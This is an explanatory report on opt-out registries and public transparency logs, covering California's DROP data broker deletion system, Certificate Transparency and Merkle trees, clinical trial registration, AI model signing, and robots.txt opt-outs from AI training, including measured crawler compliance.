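- If several people share the identifier, as a family might share a landline, the broker may keep their data but must stop selling or sharing it.
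- If nobody matches, the broker must keep the identifier and check newly collected data against it before selling any.

Finally, the broker has 45 days from the download to report to DROP whether it deleted the record, opted the people out of sale, found the data exempt or found no match. A resident who signs up just after a broker's last download may therefore wait 90 days for a result.

California has since shortened this cycle through Assembly Bill 883, which replaces each 45-day period with 30 days and cuts the longest wait to about 60 days. The governor approved the bill on 27 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 883* (2026), and CalMatters' *AB 883* (2026) lists it as Chapter 507 of that year's laws. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026) gives no separate starting date for the shorter periods, so under the state's usual rule they should take effect on 1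 January 2027. From July 2027, the law will also let the attorney general and local government lawyers sue on behalf of judges and elected officials whose data a broker fails to delete.

### How much a hash hides

In *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), CalPrivacy tells residents that hashing is "a form of encryption" and that DROP never stores or shares their raw data. The second claim is correct, but hashing is not encryption. Reading well-encrypted data requires the key, but anyone with the list of hashes can hash a guess and check whether the result is on it.

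Telephone numbers are easy to guess because DROP applies SHA-256 to the ten digits and adds nothing else. A computer that calculates a million hashes a second can try all ten billion combinations in under three hours, and one that calculates a billion a second can do it in ten seconds. It has to do this only once, because it can save the hashes in a table. At 32 bytes per hash, the full table takes up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's drive. Anyone with the table can look up every number on the list, including those that residents add later.

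The list that combines names with other details is harder to decode in bulk but gives little protection to a particular person. Someone who knows a resident's full name can try every combination of birth date and ZIP code. A century has about 36,500 birth dates, and California has at most 6,162 ZIP codes, since they lie between 90001 and 96162. That makes about 225 million combinations, which a fast computer can test in seconds. A match reveals the person's birth date and ZIP code, and that they asked for deletion.

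Advertising IDs are much safer because they are long. An ID of 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations. Trying them all at a billion a second would take around 10²² years.

A common defence is to mix a secret value into the data before hashing. CalPrivacy's published instructions do not include one. A secret value would help if an outsider stole the list, but it would not stop a dishonest broker, because every broker would need it to hash its own records.

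DROP instead limits who can get the lists and what they can do with them. Only brokers with an approved account can download them. Brokers must restrict access to people authorised to act for them, report any breach to the agency, keep only the data they need to comply, and use it for no other purpose. They are also supposed to take only the lists that match the kinds of data they already hold. As a technical protection, DROP gives every row its own reference number and does not reuse the numbers across lists, so a broker that decodes both the telephone list and the email list cannot use them to tell which entries belong to the same person.

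These measures make misuse less likely, but they depend mainly on brokers obeying the rules. Still, California's system carries less risk than the proposed do-not-email registry would have, because the companies that download its lists have given the state their names and tax numbers. A decoded telephone number also reveals much less than the information many brokers already sell.

### Sign-ups and reported deletions

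About 300,000 people had signed up by May 2026. On 15 July the total was above 345,000, and these people had entered more than 1.3 million identifiers, or nearly four each (Rosemblat and Andrusov, *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*, 2026). The total reached 450,000 by 7 August (White, *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike*) and passed 550,000 by the start of October (CalPrivacy, *DROP FAQ*, 2026). Sign-ups were therefore fastest around 1 August, when brokers had to start processing requests.

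Roughly 1.4% of California's about 39 million residents have used DROP. The Do Not Call Registry grew far faster. Signing up for DROP takes longer and requires proof of residency, but awareness probably matters more, because people notice sales calls but don't see their data being sold. In a CalPrivacy survey that White describes, only 20% of consumers had heard of the agency, which had a one-time budget of $7.9 million for advertising and outreach. Jason Bier, general counsel of the data broker Adstra, told Bloomberg Government that regulators misjudge what consumers want and that he did not expect younger people to use DROP.

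About 30% of brokers started processing requests in the first week of August, and the rest were still within the 45 days allowed. By early October, CalPrivacy reported, 99% of the people who had signed up had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. The agency describes this period as the first three months of processing, although only two had passed since 1 August.

One hundred brokers is about 15% of the roughly 650 on the registry. The rest may have had no data on the person, had only exempt data, or failed to find the data they had. The published figures do not distinguish between these cases.

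They also rest on what the brokers report. When a broker uploads its results, DROP checks that the access key is valid, the file has the right name and heading, and each status is one of the four permitted codes, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Technical and API Reference Documentation* (2026). These checks don't show whether the broker deleted anything. A broker that formats its records badly or barely searches them would report "not found", the same status as a broker with no data.

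Starting on 1 January 2028, 17 months after the first deletions, each broker must have an independent audit every three years. Under draft rules that CalPrivacy released for comment in August 2026, auditors would examine deletion logs and status reports, test the broker's deletion system and interview its staff. The broker must give the audit report to the agency only on request.

Journalists at CalMatters and The Markup, two non-profit newsrooms, planned to test compliance sooner. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked volunteers to use their legal right to find out, before the August deadline, what some of the country's largest brokers held on them. The volunteers would ask again after the deadline, and the journalists would help them see what had changed. Comparing the two answers tests more than a status code does, but it still relies on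 brokers to answer truthfully, and the largest brokers may behave better than the rest. A stronger test would be to buy data from brokers and look for people who had asked for deletion.

### Fines and unregistered brokers

A broker that fails to delete someone's data faces a fine of $200 per request per day. A broker that ignored all 550,000 requests for a single day could face a fine of $110 million. Few brokers hold data on everyone who has signed up, but one with data on a tenth of them would still risk $11 million a day.

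The fine for failing to register is far smaller, at $200 a day in total, or $73,000 for a full year. CalPrivacy set up a Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force in November 2025 and has brought more than a dozen cases against brokers, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Two in August 2026 show who stays off the registry:

- LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, sold data that included Social Security numbers and its own guesses about whether someone was "litigious". It agreed to pay $116,490, of which $30,600 was for failing to register. Most of the rest was for demanding the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers before it would let them opt out.
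- Cybba, a Boston company that sells location and browsing data for advertising, agreed to pay $52,400 for missing the 2025 registration deadline.

Both companies had an address, customers and a reason to settle, unlike the fraudulent callers who ignore the Do Not Call Registry. At $200 a day, Cybba's fine corresponds to 262 days without registration. The fine was almost nine times the $6,000 fee. A broker that cared only about the fee and expected a similar fine would therefore gain by not registering if its chance of being caught was below about one in nine. The deletion rules have since increased the possible penalty. The Act requires every data broker to delete data on request, so one that stays off the registry and never downloads the lists may now also owe $200 per request per day.

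The number of registered brokers rose from about 570 in May to more than 650 in October. Enforcement may explain part of this rise, but there is no independent count of brokers to measure the registry's coverage against. The Act regulates the companies that sell data but does not require their customers to check that a seller is registered, so CalPrivacy has to find unregistered brokers itself.

### Objections from the industry

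The most disputed question has been who counts as a data broker. Under CalPrivacy's regulations, a shop that sells information its own customers gave it becomes a broker only if it also sells information about them that it obtained elsewhere. Businesses complained that this definition could cover most digital advertising, and perhaps nearly every company operating in California. CalPrivacy answered in *FSOR Appendix A*, its published replies to comments, that a company could otherwise sell someone's data forever after a single brief interaction with them. It added that companies may still buy data to improve their own customer files if they do not resell it.

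Advertising trade associations raised more practical objections in comments published by CalPrivacy. The Act lets people use an agent to help with a request, and the associations complained that DROP had no way to authenticate these agents. They also opposed the rules on hashing and formatting. Another commenter predicted significant costs. CalPrivacy replied in its *FSOR Appendix B* that brokers need to standardise their data only for the purpose of complying.

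The associations also objected to storing the deletion lists, which is an awkward feature of the system. A broker has to keep a record of who asked for deletion, because otherwise it could buy the same information again next month and sell it without knowing that the person had objected. The rules therefore let brokers keep the minimum they need to recognise a person, which leaves hundreds of companies holding some information about people who asked to be removed from their files.

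The annual fee has also drawn criticism. CalPrivacy's board voted in August to raise it from $6,000 to $9,500 for 2027, citing the costs of residency checks, infrastructure and staff. Ben Isaacson, a privacy consultant, urged the board to use fines from unregistered brokers instead, arguing that the higher fee falls on companies that obey the law. An industry letter also asked the agency to limit enforcement during DROP's first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

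### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

People can also state an objection without joining a list. Around 2011, web browsers began to offer a setting called Do Not Track, which added the message "DNT: 1" to every request for a web page to indicate that the visitor did not want to be tracked. No law required websites to obey, and most ignored it. California only required sites to disclose how they responded. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, closed its working group on the signal in 2019.

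Global Privacy Control, which appeared in 2020, works in almost the same way. The browser sends "Sec-GPC: 1" with each request. The difference is that the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, requires a business that sells or shares personal data to treat the signal as a valid request to opt out. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, browsers will have to support such signals from 1 January 2027.

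A browser signal avoids some of the problems of a suppression list. There is no central file to steal or decode, and a website receives the objection when the person visits, without downloading anything. But the signal reaches only the sites that the browser visits, so a broker that buys its data from other companies may never receive it. A site that obeys the signal must stop selling the data but does not have to delete what it already has.

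## Web certificates and clinical trials: registries enforced by private gatekeepers

American phone companies refuse calls from delisted carriers because the FCC orders them to, but web browsers and medical journals adopted similar rules voluntarily. Major browsers reject websites whose security certificates lack proof of submission to public logs, and leading journals say they will not publish a clinical trial that its organisers failed to register before it began. Journal editors have enforced their rule much less consistently than browsers, whose software checks every connection.

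### The break-in at DigiNotar

A browser that connects to a bank needs assurance that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website therefore presents a certificate, a small file that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks who controls the domain, signs the file. Each browser or operating system has a list of the authorities it trusts, called a root store. It generally accepts a certificate for any website from any authority on the list, so one careless authority can endanger every site.

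In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June, reached the segment that held the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and thought it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for Google's sites. For weeks someone used it to pose as Google to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The misuse came to light only when somebody posted the certificate online on 28 August.

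The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not tell how many more there were, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled and the logs showed signs of tampering. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their root stores, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Better-protected internal logs would have helped the investigators, but Google would still have had no way to see that DigiNotar had issued a certificate in Google's name.

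### A public log of certificates

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after the attack, gives domain owners that view. Several organisations, including Google, Cloudflare and the certificate authority DigiCert, have run public logs to which certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue. The logs let the people named in a bad certificate find out about it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, says explicitly that the logs do not prevent an authority from issuing one.

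The authority normally sends a log a preliminary version of the certificate. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry, usually within a day. The authority puts timestamps from several logs into the finished certificate, and the browser checks them when it connects. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, check new entries for certificates that nobody requested. An owner who finds one can ask the authority to revoke it, or ask browser makers to stop trusting the authority.

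Anyone may submit a certificate, but a log accepts only those that trace back to an authority it recognises, so that no one can flood it with junk. The log must also be append-only: its operator can add entries but cannot remove or alter old ones without detection. Otherwise, an intruder could erase the evidence from a public log as easily as from DigiNotar's servers.

### A Merkle tree with eight entries

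The logs get this property from a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses a list of any length into one hash. Take a log with eight certificates. The operator first hashes each of them, which gives h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together. Two more rounds produce a single hash at the top, called the root:

```
                     root
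              /                \
          h1234                h5678
         /     \              /     \
      h12       h34        h56       h78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Altering certificate 3 changes h3, which changes h34, h1234 and finally the root. A saved copy of the root, which is only 32 bytes long with SHA-256, therefore fixes the contents and order of the whole list. Before hashing, the log also adds a 0 to the front of each certificate and a 1 to the front of each pair of hashes, so a forger cannot pass off a pair as a certificate.

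Now suppose that a browser holds certificate 3 and the root, and wants proof that the certificate is in the log. The log sends three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The browser then does the following:

1. It hashes the certificate to get h3.
2. It combines h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. It combines h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. It combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, the certificate is in the log. To fake a match, the log's operator would have to find different data that produced the same hashes, which is not feasible. The proof needs three hashes because the tree has three levels above the certificates' own hashes, and each extra level doubles the number of entries it can hold. A tree with thirty levels can hold 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, so proving that one certificate is among a billion takes about 30 hashes. The browser downloads less than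 a kilobyte of data instead of the whole list.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log held six certificates. That old root was the hash of h1234 and h56. The log now has eight certificates and sends the monitor h1234, h56 and h78. The monitor combines the first two and checks that they give the old root. It then combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, joins that to h1234, and checks the result against the new root. Since h1234 and h56 fix the first six certificates and appear in both calculations, the operator cannot have deleted, edited or reordered any of the six. The monitor must have kept the old root, because the proof covers only what has happened since that root was saved.

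### Split views and witnesses

These proofs do not stop a log from keeping two trees. A dishonest operator could show its victims a tree that contains a forged certificate for their bank, and show everyone else a tree without it. Each tree would pass every test. The victims' browsers would receive a valid proof of inclusion, while the bank's monitor would search the other tree and find nothing. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods cannot catch this, so users have to trust each log to some extent.

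Witnesses address the problem by comparing what a log presents over time. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness stores the last root it signed for each log and signs a new one only if the log supplies a valid consistency proof. A witness that has signed one version of a log will not sign a conflicting version, because no consistency proof can connect two trees that have diverged.

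A log might still show each version to a different witness. Users can prevent this by accepting only roots that a large enough share of the witnesses have signed. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and users require 11 signatures. Any two groups of 11 share at least seven members, so the log could get both versions signed only if at least seven witnesses were dishonest or hacked.

Trusted custodians around the world run 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small dedicated computers. But one Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, and Transparency.dev acknowledges that more independent organisations would make the network stronger. According to Transparency.dev, TrustFabric also runs trial witnesses and is still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* describes a similar situation at an independent network operator.

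Browsers do not yet require witnesses' signatures on website certificates, and they normally accept the logs' signed timestamps in place of a proof of inclusion. A timestamp is only a promise to publish the certificate, so log operators who colluded could sign one and never publish it. According to *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022), Google's Chrome browser at first addressed this risk by requiring every certificate to appear in at least one of Google's own logs. Chrome began auditing timestamps in 2021, and Google dropped the requirement the following year.

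Newer systems close the gap by making logging part of issuing a certificate. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, would build each certificate from a proof that it is in a log, the authority's signature, and signatures from outside parties that check the log. A certificate could then not exist until it was logged, much as a company does not exist until it is registered.

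### How browsers enforce logging

Chrome has required logging for certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* (2018), a US government notice to federal agencies. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs them from three. At least two operators must run those logs. If the timestamps are missing, Chrome rejects the certificate and displays an error. Apple and Mozilla have similar rules for their browsers.

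For years, unlogged certificates did not work in Chrome, but Google did not treat issuing them as an offence. Chrome's rejection was enough to make nearly every authority log the certificates it sold. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required authorities in Chrome's root store to log the preliminary version of every website certificate before issuing the final one. Some customers dislike logging because it publicly reveals the names of their internal servers. DigiCert tells them to use private certificates, which public browsers do not trust by default.

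Chrome receives a new list of approved logs every day. A copy that has gone 70 days without one stops enforcing the logging rule, so a computer that no longer gets updates can still reach websites, but without this protection.

Google has a great deal of power in this system because it decides which logs and certificate authorities Chrome trusts, and the policy reserves many decisions to its "sole discretion". Mozilla, which could act as a counterweight, recognises the logs on Chrome's list and sends new log operators to Google to apply (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*), though it reserves the right to reject a log on its own judgement.

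### What happened to authorities that broke the rules

In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a preliminary certificate for google.com under its Thawte brand. Google had neither requested nor authorised it (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec then admitted issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, found several more questionable certificates in the logs within a few minutes. A further audit by Symantec found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little evidence beyond Symantec's first figure.

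More failures followed, and in 2017 the browser makers agreed to end their trust in Symantec's system. Ending it overnight would have broken many innocent websites, so Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual withdrawal. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records that one version of Chrome rejected certificates issued after 1 December 2017, and the next rejected those issued before June 2016, which Google considered the riskiest. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Browsers had kept trusting Symantec for more than two years after the google.com discovery, even though its own log entries had exposed the problem.

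Browsers have since dropped other certificate authorities. Chrome and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust in November 2024. According to Cloudflare, Entrust then arranged to supply its customers with certificates from another authority, SSL.com. In 2025 Chrome dropped Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cited a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve.

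In that last case, Chrome also used the logs to apply the cut-off. It rejects any certificate from either authority whose earliest log timestamp is later than 31 July 2025, and continues to accept older ones until they expire. An authority could write a false date in its own certificate but could not backdate the log timestamps without the log operators' help.

Logging fails if nobody reads the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that looks up domain names. Fina said they were for internal testing. All twelve were in the public logs, and Cloudflare runs both a log and a monitoring service for its customers. Yet Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it learned of them only in September 2025,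 from outsiders, and mishandled the first two reports. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to check by hand.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did. Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". Most software that looks up domain names does not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs and they would have worked just as well with that software.

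### Medical journals and the registration of trials

Clinical trials had a different problem with missing records. A company that ran several trials of a drug could publish only the favourable ones, and doctors who read the journals would think the drug better than it was. A 1997 US law required researchers to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but many did not do so even after the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

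In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would consider a trial for publication only if the organisers had registered it. Organisers had to register any trial that began recruiting after 1 July 2005 before enrolling the first patient. They had until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way.

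Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the number of registered trials rose in response from 13,153 to 22,714, an increase of 73% in five months. Much of this was a backlog of existing trials meeting the deadline, and nobody had a count of the trials that remained unregistered. Companies also left the primary outcome field, which gives the main measure by which a trial will judge the treatment, blank in 24% of the new industry records. Still, companies that had ignored the registry for five years submitted thousands of records once publication depended on it.

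The journals enforced their rule less strictly than they had announced. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 trial reports from high-impact journals. They found no registration for 28%, and only 46% had been registered with a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. An editor who rejects an unregistered trial may lose an important paper to a competitor, whereas a browser vendor loses little by rejecting one certificate, since the website can quickly get another.

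### The legal duty to report results

A journal also has no power over a company that does not want to publish. Congress tried to cover this case in 2007 with a law that requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine offenders more than $10,000 a day, or over $3.6 million for results that are a year late.

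DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% and at any point for 64%, and punctuality had not improved since July 2018. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law, and such a notice gives the sponsor another 30 days to comply. By the end of 2024 the FDA had sent only a handful more and had not fined anyone.

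The figures for the journals' threat and the law measure different things, so they cannot show which worked better. Registering a trial takes much less work than preparing its results, and the 73% is growth in the number of entries, not the share of researchers who complied. The comparison does suggest that large fines deter sponsors no better than they deter illegal callers when neither expects to pay. Researchers who wanted to publish in a leading journal, by contrast, had to assume that an editor might ask for a registration number.

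### Outcomes changed after the fact

Registering a trial in advance also makes it harder for researchers to change its main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a trial measures 20 independent outcomes of a treatment that does nothing, and tests each at the usual 5% significance threshold. The chance that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the researchers can then present that outcome as the one they had planned to study, a useless treatment will often appear to work.

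ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every version of an entry with its date. Suppose the sponsor of a heart drug trial registers deaths within a year as the primary outcome, then replaces it with hospital admissions two months after the trial ends. Anyone can open the old version and see the switch. A sponsor can have honest reasons for a change, for example when deaths turn out to be too rare to measure. The dates show whether the sponsor made the change before or after the data came in.

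Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials in this way as five leading journals published them. They compared each article with the trial's protocol or, where no earlier protocol was available, its registry entry. In 58 trials, they found misreporting of outcomes serious enough to write to the journal for a correction. On average, the articles left out almost half of the planned secondary outcomes and added about five new ones without saying so. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters. They had not used the information already available to catch the discrepancies.

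Registration may nevertheless have changed what researchers report. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two did. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard care that patients in the comparison groups received, so the whole difference can't be attributed to registration.

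The edit history is weaker than a Merkle tree because readers have to trust the US National Library of Medicine, which operates the registry, not to rewrite old versions. Researchers who have downloaded copies could notice if it did. Both techniques record what somebody entered and when, but not whether it is true. Fina's certificates named a fictional company in Zagreb, and the logs accepted them. Similarly, a researcher who invents patients can register the trial on time and leave the entry unchanged.

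### Signed AI models

Developers have begun to use the same kind of log for AI models. The files of a model that anyone can download are often copied from site to site, and someone could replace them with a version that contains malicious code or behaves differently. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool for signing models, which it developed with Google, the chip maker NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

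The tool hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. A publisher can sign with Sigstore, a free signing service for software. Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity through an existing account, such as a company email login, issues a certificate that lasts for minutes, and records the signature in a public log built on a Merkle tree. Whoever downloads the model hashes the files again and checks the signature and the proof that the log includes it.

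An ordinary signature would also reveal altered files. The log helps when a thief takes over the publisher's account and signs a fake, because the signature appears in public, where the publisher can find it. This works only if the publisher monitors the log, which Cloudflare was not doing. Witnesses can also check that everyone sees the same log, and Transparency.dev lists Sigstore among the logs that an early witness network covered. *AgentHub* proposes signed records for AI agents as well.

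Model signing is voluntary, and a publisher may sign with its own key and skip the log. The programming language Go shows how a stricter system could work. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) explains that Google logs the name, version and hash of every package version that its Go download service handles. The standard download command checks a proof of inclusion before it accepts a package, so programmers are protected without doing anything. Sites that host AI models, or the programs that load them, could likewise refuse any model that is not in a log.

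Such a refusal would stop tampered copies and make publishers traceable. It would not show what data went into a model or whether its safety tests were conducted honestly. A developer who had deliberately trained a model to misbehave could still sign and log it.

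## Registries and signals for keeping work out of AI training

AI developers train models on text, pictures and music from the web, usually without asking the creators. Writers, artists and publishers in the European Union have a legal right to refuse, but no dependable way to tell every developer. They can attach a refusal to a website or file, or enter the work in a registry. Such a registry is a suppression list, like the Do Not Call Registry, but it lists works instead of telephone numbers.

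### The right to refuse in European law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works on the web. Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3, which allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research.

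The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and honouring these reservations. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Under its Measure 1.3, signatories promise to follow robots.txt, the most common opt-out signal, and other agreed protocols (Open Future, 2026). Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

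Some dispute that the mining permission covers AI training. According to Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul* (2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee concluded that large-scale training goes far beyond what the permission allows. If so, developers would need permission for every protected work, and a registry of refusals would be largely unnecessary. But the AI Act explicitly refers to Article 4(3), and Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* takes this as confirmation that EU legislators meant the opt-out to apply to AI.

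### Opt-outs for sites, files and works

A website can state its wishes in robots.txt, a text file that crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) should read before anything else. The convention dates from 1994. The file below asks GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay out, and lets every other bot in:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

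A robots.txt file is easy to write, but it applies to a location on the web rather than to a particular work. A photographer cannot edit the file of a newspaper site that publishes her pictures, or of a stranger's blog that copies them. Unless site owners block all bots, including the search engines that bring them readers, they have to keep track of the names of the bots they want to block.

AI companies have made it somewhat easier for sites to refuse AI training while allowing other uses. OpenAI and Anthropic each use separate names for the bots that collect training data, index pages for AI search and fetch pages at a user's request, so a site can refuse one and admit the others. Google lets sites use the name Google-Extended to control how some of its AI models may use their pages, without changing what its search crawler visits.

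A file can also carry a refusal in its metadata, the descriptive information stored inside it. C2PA, a standard for recording where a file came from, has a field for this. The refusal stays with the file until someone removes it. Project DisCo, a blog run by a technology trade association, notes that web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files. Anyone can alter the metadata, and it goes out of date when the copyright changes hands, so two copies of the same work may contain opposite instructions.

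A registry stores an author's refusal to allow AI training separately from the copies of the work. A developer computes a code from a copy and looks it up in the registry, so it doesn't matter which site the copy came from or what happened to its metadata. The author can change the entry for all copies at once. However, nothing in a copy indicates that the developer should check the registry.

The EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, compared these methods in 2025. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), it found none of them ideal, especially because none has a built-in means of enforcement. It called robots.txt the de facto standard but only a temporary solution, because the file cannot distinguish well between works or between uses.

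### How crawlers respond to robots.txt

Until recently there was little evidence on whether bots obey robots.txt. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their university over 40 days in early 2025. The visitors included 130 bots that gave a recognisable name and many that did not. On one busy site, the researchers also changed the robots.txt file every two weeks to test how bots responded. They used the normal file, which closed only a few minor pages, as a baseline. They then asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, later asked most bots to keep to one section of the site, and finally asked most bots to stay off the site altogether. The last two rules exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

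For the waiting rule, the researchers measured the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, and for the other rules, the share of requests that went to permitted pages. Robots.txt itself was always permitted, so a bot that obeyed the total ban would request only that file.

| Type of bot | 30-second wait | One section only | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
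| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Crawlers for search-engine marketing | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Browsers without a visible window | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average for all bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Bots that collect training data obeyed a total ban more than twice as well as a partial one, although bots on average are less likely to comply with stricter rules, as Kim and colleagues conclude. GPTBot kept to the permitted section in only 31% of its requests under the partial ban but complied fully with the total ban. Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazon's Amazonbot complied fully with both.

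Some of the 62% average is coincidence, because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to. The other two averages count requests, and a bot that obeys makes few of them. If ten bots read the ban and leave after one request each, while another ignores it and takes 990 pages, compliance by this measure is 1%, although ten of the eleven bots obeyed. The measure is useful to a site concerned about how much bots copy, but it is a poor guide to how many companies comply.

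Companies' promises did not reliably predict how their bots behaved. Apple says Applebot respects robots.txt, but only 4% of its requests complied with the total ban. PerplexityBot, whose operator made no such promise, kept to the permitted section 90% of the time. ByteDance made no such promise either, and its bot, Bytespider, almost completely ignored both access rules.

In each of the two stricter tests, 15 of the 47 bots did not request robots.txt. Among AI assistants and AI search crawlers, fewer than 40% consistently reread the file at least once a week, so even a bot that obeys it may take a long time to pick up a new refusal.

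Bots can also use a false name, because the name is only text that the sender fills in. The researchers found 18 bots that sent over 90% of their requests from one network and a few from elsewhere, and treated those few as probably sent by impostors. Requests under the name of Googlebot, which many sites allow on all their pages, came from more than 20 unexpected networks. These networks sent only 33 of the 9,103 Googlebot requests, so impostors can explain just a small part of the noncompliance, though the university's own filters had probably stopped others earlier. Cryptographic signatures on requests would make such impersonation much harder.

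More recent figures show how few sites refuse. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites in October 2026. They found that 82% named no AI crawler. Only 18 sites, or 3%, refused a bot that collects training data, and three refused a bot for AI search. Startups want AI systems to mention them, so the figures would look very different for newspapers. The authors also run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. But European law permits training on whatever a site has not reserved.

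### Spawning's registry and Common Crawl's list

The best-known attempt at a registry of works came from the startup Spawning. In 2022 it released a tool called Have I Been Trained? that let artists search for their pictures in LAION-5B, a public list of links to 5.85 billion images that developers used to train image generators. Artists who found their work there could mark it for exclusion, and Spawning recorded these opt-outs in its Do Not Train registry.

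Stability AI agreed to honour the registry when it trained the third version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, also agreed to honour it. Competitors such as Midjourney and OpenAI made no such promise at the time.

By March 2023 Spawning's registry held about 80 million works, equal to about 1.4% of LAION-5B. Individual artists had entered only some 40,000. Nearly all the rest came through deals with large image hosts, such as the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. An artist may have thousands of pictures to register, compared with one or two telephone numbers, and many may be online in places the artist doesn't know about. The registry also identified works by their web addresses, so opting out one copy of a picture didn't cover copies at other addresses.

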